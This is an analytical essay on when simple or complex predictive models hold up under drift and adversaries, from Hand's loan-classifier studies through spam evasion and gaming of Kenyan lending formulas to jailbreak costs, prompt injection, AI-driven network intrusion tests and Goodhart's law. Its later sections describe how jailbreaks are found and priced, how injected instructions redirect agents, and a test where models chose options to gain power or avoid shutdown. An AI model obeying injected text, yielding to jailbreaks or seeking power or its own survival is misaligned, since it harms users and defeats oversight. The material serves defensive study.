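If τ and ρ are both 0.5, one input explains 25% of the variance, two explain 33% and three explain 37.5%. Even an unlimited number would explain only 50%, because each new input mostly duplicates information in the others.

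Hand then picked ten standard data sets at random. For each, he compared the best published result he could find with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with straight boundaries. The baseline was to put every case in the commonest class. Four of the ten show the range:

| Data set | Baseline error | Linear error | Best error | Share of possible gain from linear method |
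|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% |
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |

The linear method achieved at least 85% of the possible gain on every data set and more than 90% on seven. But Hand's colleague Willi Sauerbrei pointed out that a method can achieve most of the gain and still make many more errors than the best method. When classifying image segments, the linear method made nearly six times as many mistakes as the best one. Hand replied that such differences affect few cases and may vanish in practice. That is reasonable for a bank sorting loan applications, but less so for a self-driving car, where the few remaining mistakes may kill people.

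To show the effect of drift, Hand used records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions, to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers. He then tested both on other customers, in the order they had borrowed. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree before about then, because it had to wait two years to find out which of its first 5,000 customers repaid, and by that time it was dealing with roughly the 40,000th.

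Suppose a fine detail adds *b* to the outcome in the training data and *b*\* after the world has changed. A model that learned the detail is now off by *b*\* − *b*, and a model that ignored it is off by *b*\*. If *b* is positive, the first model is more accurate as long as *b*\* is more than half of *b*. A complex model can therefore remain more accurate than a simple one through a good deal of drift, but it does worse if most of its details disappear or reverse.

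### What Hand's critics said

Three of the published replies accepted part of the argument. In one, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) agreed that flexible methods need not produce dramatically lower error rates in many applications, but said that even overhyped methods can be important progress. In another, *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, Holte (2006) added evidence for simple rules. He had earlier found that a rule using a single input was typically only about three percentage points less accurate than a sophisticated decision tree. But he also described a way to compare models without knowing how common each class will be or how serious each kind of mistake will be, so small differences can sometimes be meaningful despite this uncertainty.

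Stine, in his *Comment*, agreed that simple models accomplish a lot, but had expected Hand to offer many more examples of complex models failing in practice. The complaint is fair, because the bank comparison involves only one tree and one lender, and Hand reports that the tree's lead over the linear rule faded, not that the linear rule became better. Stine also mentioned methods designed for drift, such as Kalman filters, which keep updating an estimate as new data arrive. Hand, in his *Rejoinder*, granted that these exist but asked how often anyone builds them into a classification rule.

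In the 2025 Ockham paper, Dubova and colleagues write that if epidemiologists believe a virus spreads in much the same way everywhere, they have a reason to use a model with few parameters. This seems to conflict with the stable-world principle, which recommends complex algorithms for stable situations, but the two are compatible if we separate differences between places from changes over time. A model needs extra parameters to represent differences between places, and it can learn them from data about each place, but there is no data yet on future changes.

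Gigerenzer's preference for simple rules is therefore best supported where the world changes over time and recent data are scarce, as in the flu comparison. Even there, a simple rule has to adapt. Hand's linear rule and his tree were both fixed, and a bank that never updated them would eventually have trouble with both.

The Ockham paper also suggests combining the two approaches by training a complex model first, then fitting a simple one to reproduce its answers. A simple model made this way can be about as accurate as the complex one, while simple models trained directly on the data often miss useful patterns. This gives a bank a rule it can read and check, though the rule will go out of date if the patterns behind it change.

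### A shorter list of words to avoid

Against an opponent, a simple rule has the advantage that people can inspect and repair it quickly. Adding one name to one message fixed the flaw in Needham and Schroeder's protocol. But the flaw had gone unnoticed for seventeen years, so being short didn't make the protocol safe.

A simple rule is also easy for an outsider to work out. Suppose a shop blocks every payment above a secret limit between $0 and $1,024. A thief can find the limit to the nearest dollar in ten tries by halving the range each time, then keep every payment just below it.

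Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 study, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that a spam filter with fewer inputs can give a spammer more to exploit. They trained four types of filter, from naive Bayes to a neural network, on 3,172 emails from a collection based on the energy company Enron's mail, and tested them on 2,000 others. Half the messages were spam. The filters used between 5 and 1,000 words as inputs, starting with those whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail.

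A simulated spammer then rewrote the test spam. He could send only a limited number of test messages, and he gave up if the changes would spoil his message too much. The filters tended to need more words to reach their lowest error than they did without the spammer. If a filter looks for "money", a spammer can write "cash", and if it looks for "clearance", he can write "claerance". Neither change does much harm to his message, and a filter that checks only a few words is less likely to include the substitutes.

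Li and Vorobeychik also tried treating all the variants of a word as one input. On the Enron mail, this often worked better than existing methods designed to withstand opponents, though it did relatively poorly on a second collection of mail. The number of inputs matters less than how easily a spammer can avoid each one. The grouped filter has fewer inputs but is harder to evade, because the spammer gains nothing by switching between variants.

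"Simple" in these results means having few parts. A linear filter that uses 1,000 words has many parts but is still inflexible, so the results don't show that a more flexible model would resist the spammer better.

### Paying people to fool a formula

Lending apps in Kenya decide how much to lend based partly on how applicants use their phones. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, worked out the pattern, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), who recount the case in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a formula can account for such manipulation in advance.

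The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these payments to measure how easily people could change each kind of behaviour. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it guessed to be, for example, a high earner. Only some participants saw the formula it used to guess.

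The theory is simple for a single behaviour. Someone who would normally make *x*<sub>0</sub> calls chooses a new number *x* to maximise the reward minus the effort:

β*x* − ½*c*(*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)²

where β is the payment per call and *c* measures how hard it is to change the number of calls. The best choice is *x* = *x*<sub>0</sub> + β/*c*. The standard formula for income added 0.625 cents for each call a person made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. The estimated values of *c* were 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so a typical participant who knew the formula should make about one extra call and send 11 fewer texts a week.

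If everyone sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the lender could correct for it by adding a constant. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so the number of texts partly measured skill at gaming. The adjusted formula therefore cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, which gives a typical person a reason to send only about three fewer. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

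Across all the traits that the app tried to guess, the typical gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them was:

| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard formula increased the error by 23%. The adjusted formula, even when participants could see it, was only 9% less accurate than the standard formula was when kept secret. Secrecy helped in the short run because participants who had to guess the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. The fraudster with the SIM cards shows why a lender can't count on secrecy for long.

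Both formulas in the experiment were linear and used at most three inputs, so the experiment doesn't compare simple models with complex ones. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither formula predicted income well. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), suggests that some benefits of highly flexible models may shrink once people start gaming them. That suggestion comes from economic theory about contracts, and the experiment didn't test it.

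The experiment shows that a developer can make a formula harder to game without making it more complex. Participants could easily send more texts, but found it much harder to change how their texting varied from day to day. A short formula built on inputs that are hard to change can be hard to cheat even when everyone knows the formula.

Few lenders could run such an experiment before every launch. The same researchers tried a survey instead, asking people how they would respond to various payments, and reported the results in the online appendix to a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). According to their model, when participants can see the formula, basing it on the survey answers would reduce the error in guessing income from $3.88 to $3.64. Basing it on observed behaviour would reduce the error to $3.59. The survey did not improve guesses of intelligence.

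Regular retraining may not be enough either. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a lender that refits its formula after every round of gaming, in an example where gaming does great harm. The lender kept switching between two kinds of bad formula for 1,000 rounds. Each formula fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as people responded to it. Dalvi and colleagues' filter had similarly alternated between two levels of performance.

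When a model faces opponents, then, Gigerenzer's claim mostly fails as a rule about complexity. Stripe's larger model caught far more card testing than its older ones, and a three-input formula in Kenya became more robust through a better choice of inputs and weights. But his broader warning still holds, since a model can fit past data very well and fail when conditions change.

### Changing the setting

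A company can also leave the model alone and change the conditions it operates in. Gigerenzer meant this when he said that getting the most out of AI means making the world more predictable. This works well against natural hazards because they don't respond to the change. When Waymo withdrew from freeways, for example, city streets did not become more dangerous as a result.

Rate limits, identity checks and deposits can have a similar effect on spam. In the earlier example, a spammer spends $200 to find a wording that passes and earns a twentieth of a cent per message. Suppose the mail company lets each new account send only 1,000 messages a day and takes a day to block a new wording. Each account then earns him 50 cents, so he needs 400 accounts to break even. If accounts are free, he will open more than 400. But if an identity check raises the cost of an account to $1, he loses 50 cents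 on each one, however good his wording is.

A deposit costs honest people less. If every sender puts down $10 and loses it for sending spam, a spammer loses far more than the 50 cents he could earn. An honest sender gets the money back unless the company makes a mistake. If the company wrongly keeps one honest deposit in 1,000, honest senders lose an average of one cent each. But some people can't spare $10.

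None of these measures requires the filter to recognise new wording, and they may let a company use a simpler filter. When Li and Vorobeychik optimised a filter against their simulated spammer, the filter used fewer words if the spammer could send fewer test messages, so limiting tests reduces how much the filter has to cover.

Unlike natural hazards, opponents also respond to the new setting. A spammer who can't afford the identity check may move to a company without one, or use a fake identity, which AI has made cheaper. The company that added the check then has to defend it as well as the filter.

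Gigerenzer's advice therefore needs to change when there is an opponent. Making the world more predictable helps a self-driving car cope with road works, but an email provider gains more from limiting what spammers can do and earn, and it may do better if its own behaviour is harder to predict. In both cases the restrictions burden some people, such as a passenger whose trip takes longer without the freeway or an honest sender who has no identity papers.

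## Which kind of novelty do deployed AI systems meet?

People bring large language models almost any problem they can put into words, whereas a spam filter is used only to sort email. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and turn them into agents by letting them browse websites, run programs or send emails. Most unfamiliar requests come from people who have an unusual problem. Some come from people who want help with a crime and are trying to get past the safeguards developers use to make the model refuse. By 2026, opponents could also have an AI system do much of the searching for ways past these safeguards.

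### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, but the public sends it far more, up to billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That still allows nearly three million failures in a billion requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from the same test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it the next time. One refusal therefore doesn't show whether a request never works or only rarely does. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful answer, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

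They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use for record floods. It works better here if we first convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set *S* to 1/*n* to find the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, and used that score as their forecast for the worst of *n* requests. So −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

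Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. That cuts −ln *p* by a third, so each further tenfold increase should cut it by another third:

| Requests | −ln *p* for the worst one | Its chance of getting a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
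| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

The developer in this invented example would probably see no harmful answers in the test, but has good reason to expect some after release. Small chances also add up over many requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

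To check the method, Jones and colleagues had one model write up to 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances, and measured how other models responded. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

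A factor of ten is a wide margin, and these tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, though a model can give the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term. There, the method was right in 75% of its predictions about whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

The method also worked on requests that weren't hostile. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 standing instructions of the kind companies give models, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to such questions may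 differ from what it does as an agent.

All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Even the requests about dangerous substances belong to the natural long tail under the dependence test, because the model that wrote them received no feedback on which ones worked and would have written the same requests for any target model. A person who rewords a request after each refusal violates the assumption. The worst of that person's next hundred requests depends on how well they search, which randomly drawn requests cannot measure, however many are drawn.

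Ordinary users can break the assumption too. When a new model turns out to be good at something, people start using it for that, so the requests change in response to the model even though nobody is looking for its errors. A trial with a few early users won't show this change. Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of requests they started with, which is still far short of billions.

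### The price of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but that it took more work than before. The testers asked two leading models, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. They defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to defeat the second's.

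Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and the testers often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on others. This is partly because some safeguards cover only one subject, and partly because some harmful requests resemble innocent ones so closely that a company can't block them without also turning away honest users. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The seven-hour test covered a different subject, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker.

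The nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars instead of hours. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, had a program recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts, and tried these on four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one that worked in every subject cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards also failed for less than $300. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

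FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Defences tested on a fixed set of attacks tend to do worse against attackers who adapt. A criminal can also choose which model to attack, so a $14,000 jailbreaking cost on one model won't stop him if another costs $58 to jailbreak and is nearly as useful.

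Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys them. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, such attacks were succeeding less often than before, but skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

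An attacker's chance of success rises with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's measurements for a model from February 2026 that operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. The actual rate after 200 attempts is lower, which suggests that in some situations attacks fail however often the attacker tries.

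Newer models do better on some of these tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection.

It isn't always clear whether an attack has worked. When a researcher publicly claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources (as reported by SecurityWeek). Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give useful help.

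### When an AI system does the searching

AI systems have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software. Programmers wrote most of that software by hand, so these aren't flaws in a learned model, but an attacker still looks for inputs that make a particular system fail.

In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems looked for software flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 of 63 and repaired 43, according to TechInformed. Half a year later, models were finding many flaws that nobody had planted. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it fixed in 2025.

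In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 security flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in total that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

Attackers can use the same skill. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

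GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. But the network's designers had reviewed its security with likely threats in mind, and the models still found routes that nobody had meant to leave open.

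The evidence about fraud is weaker. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) cites a warning that deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, had risen to 20% of fraud attempts. That figure doesn't show how many of the attempts worked or whether total fraud went up.

When searching costs less, an opponent needs fewer successes to make a profit. The spammer in the earlier example spent $200 to find a wording that passed and needed 400,000 delivered messages to break even. If an AI system finds the wording for $2, he needs only 4,000. A mail company that used to make spam unprofitable by blocking each new wording after 100,000 messages would now have to block it within 4,000.

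### Are the flaws few or endless?

Defenders can use the same AI systems, and can often start first because they have the software before its users do. Whether this lets them win depends on how many flaws the software has. If it has 500, defenders who search hard enough could eventually fix nearly all of them, but if the number is practically endless, an attacker will always find one they missed.

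Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws, attackers find 50, and 10 are on both lists. The defenders have found a fifth of the flaws the attackers found, so they have probably found about a fifth of all flaws, which makes the total about 500. If the lists had nothing in common, the total would probably be much larger. Both sides tend to find the easiest flaws first, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low.

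By fixing the 100 flaws they found, the defenders have removed only 10 of the attackers' 50, the ones both sides had found. Even if the defenders had found and fixed 450 of the 500, the attackers would still have about five, and one may be enough for an attack. Having few flaws in the system fully benefits defenders only when they have found almost all of them.

Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Its engineers build Firefox out of separate parts that people can understand, which limits the program's complexity. They say Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that human experts can, and has found none that a top expert could not have found. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that automatic tools had missed. That advantage shrinks once everyone can find flaws easily.

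This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that searches about as well as the best people would find only the flaws that such people can find, whether or not stranger ones exist. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws shortly after Opus 4.6 had found 22. Part of the difference may come from a longer search, but it shows that the number found depends on the searcher as well as the software. In DARPA's contest, the share of flaws that the systems missed could be measured only because the organisers had planted the flaws themselves.

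Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Suppose they add 20 a month and defenders find and fix 10% of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws then settles at 20 / 0.1 = 200, where defenders fix as many as programmers add. If AI helps defenders find and fix half of them each month, the number settles at 40. But if AI also lets programmers write so much more code that they add 100 flaws a month, it goes back up to 200. Mozilla's engineers acknowledge this risk in a footnote, warning that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand.

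Language models are harder to protect than browsers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem, in which databases mistook text from a website's visitors for commands. Programmers largely solved that problem by keeping commands and data separate, which blocked every version of the attack without anyone having to list them. A language model has no such separation, because it processes its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely solved, and warns against blocking known phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

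In an exercise with the security company Gray Swan, the AI Security Institute identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Many of these may be versions of the same few weaknesses, just as most copies of the Christchurch video were versions of a few hundred edits, so the total may support him less than it seems to. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that defences against all of them already exist.

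Both descriptions can be right, because one refers to the number of wordings and the other to the number of classes of attack. If defenders can stop a whole class with one repair, they don't need to worry about how many wordings it contains. But when developers repair a learned model by training it on examples, they can't be sure which other attacks the repair will stop. In Go, the retrained programs kept losing to new variations of the same trap.

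A flaw in Firefox is usually in a specific part of the code, where a programmer can fix it and test the fix. Defenders who search for such flaws before attackers do therefore have a realistic chance of making them scarce, at least in software that changes slowly and is maintained by a well-staffed team. There is no comparable evidence that defenders can find all the inputs that mislead a language model.

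Developers can still make it harder for attackers to find weaknesses. OpenAI has trained an AI system to attack the company's own models so that it can fix their weaknesses before wider deployment (*GPT-Red*, 2026). But developers and attackers can each miss weaknesses that the other finds, so even if OpenAI's system found none, that would not prove that none remained.

Defenders also have limited time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that the best of these models perform about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models did four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A company that gets early access to a new model therefore has roughly four to seven months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds before many attackers can run a similar search in private.

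### Does broad training make an exception?

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle calls for well-defined problems and plentiful data. Language models have the data, but much of what people ask them is not well defined. If the models do well anyway, breadth of training may partly make up for the lack of clear rules.

Learned skill seems to carry over to the natural long tail. The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets of open-ended questions, one about biology and one about chemistry. Each has more than 280 questions on topics such as experimental design. People with doctorates in these subjects scored 38% on the biology set, while the best models scored roughly 61% by 2025. Models had also overtaken experts at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory from photographs and a beginner's description. Such problems have no fixed list of possible causes, and the models had probably not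 seen these exact questions before.

These results are evidence against the "well-defined" part of the principle but not against the part about data. A case that would be new to a narrow model may closely resemble something in a very large training collection, or combine parts that appear there separately. The questions also measure average performance. Jones and colleagues' forecasts show that a model can handle nearly every request well and still fail on a few, and these failures start to matter when there are billions of requests.

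Broad training doesn't offer the same protection against opponents. Using data from a public competition, the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks. Differences in test scores explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The companies had put very different amounts of work into their safeguards, so ability might matter more if that work were equal. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on this work, and FAR.AI likewise attributes the strongest results in its test to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence.

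A model's greater ability can even help an attacker. If the model can interpret something that the simpler program monitoring it can't, the attacker may be able to exploit the difference. A more capable agent can also do more damage when someone misleads it.

David C's main advice is therefore to limit what a misled agent can do. While the agent is reading an email from a stranger, for instance, it should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. Ordinary software can enforce this limit whatever the email says, even if nobody foresaw the wording. But an agent that can't act on a stranger's email also can't book a meeting the stranger asks for, so the limit makes the agent less useful.

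## Can failures be adversarial when nobody is hostile?

Spammers and jailbreakers want a system to fail, but the inputs a model receives can also shift towards its particular errors when everyone involved means well, or when nobody is involved.

### Applicants who know the rule

People who apply for a loan mostly want the money and don't care whether the bank's model is accurate. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this situation as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, has true features *x* and can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). Contestant makes the change if being accepted is worth more than that cost.

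Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and only those whose true score is at least 60 would repay. Applicants can raise their scores, say by moving money between accounts before applying, but each point costs them a tenth of what the loan is worth, so nobody will add more than 10 points. If the bank sets the cut-off at 60, people with true scores between 50 and 60 will get loans they can't repay. If it sets the cut-off at 70 instead, only people with true scores of at least 60 will bother to reach it, and the bank's decisions will be as accurate as if nobody had gamed the score.

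This works because the costs are simple. Hardt and colleagues proved that for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. For a natural class of cost functions, however, Jury can get as close as it likes, even without knowing everything about the applicants.

The higher cut-off hurts honest people who score between 60 and 70, because they now have to spend money to qualify even though they were already creditworthy. If some group pays twice as much per point, its members can gain only 5 points, so those between 60 and 65 lose loans they would have repaid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) warns that defending a rule against gaming can make it less fair in this way.

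The model also assumes that applicants calculate perfectly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues for a more realistic account of their behavior, and participants' wrong guesses in the Kenyan experiment support that argument.

The applications depend on the bank's rule, so they aren't part of a natural long tail, but not all of them are adversarial novelty either. An applicant who moves from 55 to 60 causes a mistake when the cut-off is 60, while one who moves from 65 to 70 prevents a mistake when the cut-off is 70. Some people also respond by improving, and *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies how a firm can encourage this, for example by rewarding applicants who become better able to repay.

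### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect its own accuracy without anyone trying to influence the forecaster. As *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out, a forecast of a serious epidemic may lead to drastic public health measures, and then look wrong because the measures worked.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their theory, the distribution of cases *P<sub>f</sub>* depends on the model *f*, as it does with an opponent. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that arise when people use this one. Its developers then have no reason to change it after looking at the latest data.

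Suppose an epidemic would cause 1,000 cases if nobody took precautions, and people's precautions prevent half a case for every case forecast. A forecast of *F* then leads to 1,000 − 0.5*F* cases, so a forecast of 1,000 leads to 500. If the forecaster always predicts the latest case count, the next forecasts are 500, 750, 625 and 688, and they settle at 667, where the forecast matches the number of cases.

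Now suppose people react more strongly and prevent 1.2 cases for every case forecast. A forecast of 1,000 leads to no cases, so the next forecast is zero, nobody takes precautions, and 1,000 people fall ill. The forecaster will alternate between these two mistakes forever, even though a forecast of 455 would have been right. Perdomo and colleagues worked out in general how weak the reaction must be for this kind of retraining to converge.

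A learner that adjusts more gradually can avoid the problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to performative stability. In this example, predicting the average of all past outcomes meets that condition. After a first forecast of 1,000, the next five forecasts are 0, 500, 467, 460 and 458, and later ones approach 455.

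Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose a bank predicts that a customer will default and therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which causes her to default. The prediction was accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish learning, in which a model gets better at predicting people as they are, from steering, in which its predictions change what people do. Both can reduce the error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) asks whether a predictor is worth having just because it agrees with outcomes it helped to cause.

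Self-defeating forecasts move the cases towards the model's errors, while self-fulfilling ones move them away. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as a special case of performative prediction. This is formally correct, but the theory's usual guarantees don't carry over to attacks so easily. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the theory assumes that people respond smoothly to the model, instead of modelling what they want. Roughly, a small change to the model must cause only a small change in the data. This assumption is reasonable for a city reading a flu forecast. But if a mail company drops one word from its list of suspicious words, a spammer may put that word in every message.

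### Bacteria, drugs and laboratory tests

The flu virus didn't respond to Google's formula, but viruses and bacteria do adapt to what people use against them. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from a certain antibiotic. An infection of 10 billion bacteria then contains about 100 resistant ones before treatment starts. The drug kills the others and the 100 multiply, whereas a different drug would have left different survivors.

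The mutations arise by chance, whatever the doctor prescribes. The drug then selects among them, so mutation and selection together amount to a search for bacteria the drug can't kill. Doctors can make this search much harder by giving two drugs at once. If resistance to the second drug requires a separate and equally rare mutation, only one bacterium in 10<sup>16</sup> has both. If each patient carries 10 billion bacteria, about one patient in a million has such a bacterium. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

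The same pathogen can therefore count as natural or adversarial under the dependence test. A resistant strain belongs to the natural long tail for someone forecasting next week's infections, because it would have spread whatever model the forecaster used, but it is adversarial novelty for someone designing a drug or a vaccine. The two roles overlap when health officials use a forecast to decide which strains next winter's flu vaccine will cover, because the forecast then affects which strains can spread.

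Detection can have the same effect. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a variant of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests looked for. People who carried it tested negative and went untreated, so they went on infecting others. The variant was more common in counties that relied on those tests than in counties that used a different one. It had become common because those particular tests missed it, just as a spam wording becomes common because a particular filter misses it, but nobody had designed the variant to evade them.

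### Choosing the best by a flawed score

Developers create a similar kind of selection whenever they generate many options and keep the one with the highest score. The risk is described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, illustrates the first with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone.

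| Variant | Why the score misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It measures quality with some error | The tallest candidate is usually good, but seldom the best |
| Extremal | Its link with quality breaks down at extreme values | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Score and quality share a cause, so raising one needn't raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding doesn't make an answer informative |
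| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates it | A spammer adds harmless words |

Only the last of these needs an opponent. The other three can do as much damage, because an error that would seldom matter in a randomly chosen option can matter a great deal in the option that scores highest.

Suppose an engineer wants the best of *N* designs, whose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. She scores each design, and each score equals the design's quality plus a random, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The score of a randomly chosen design is as likely to be too low as too high, but choosing the highest score favours designs with large positive errors as well as good designs. Because quality and error vary by the same amount, on average half of the winning score's lead over 50 is error.

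Now suppose the scoring program also has a bug that adds 100 points to one design in 1,000, regardless of quality. On average, the winners turn out like this:

| Designs compared | True quality of the winner | How much the score overstates it | True quality if the scorer has the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 61 | 11 | 61 |
| 100 | 68 | 18 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 23 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 27 | 61 |

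Without the bug, a longer search makes the score more misleading but still finds better designs. The engineer can also correct the overestimate. Since half of the lead is error, a design that scores 90 probably has a quality of about 70.

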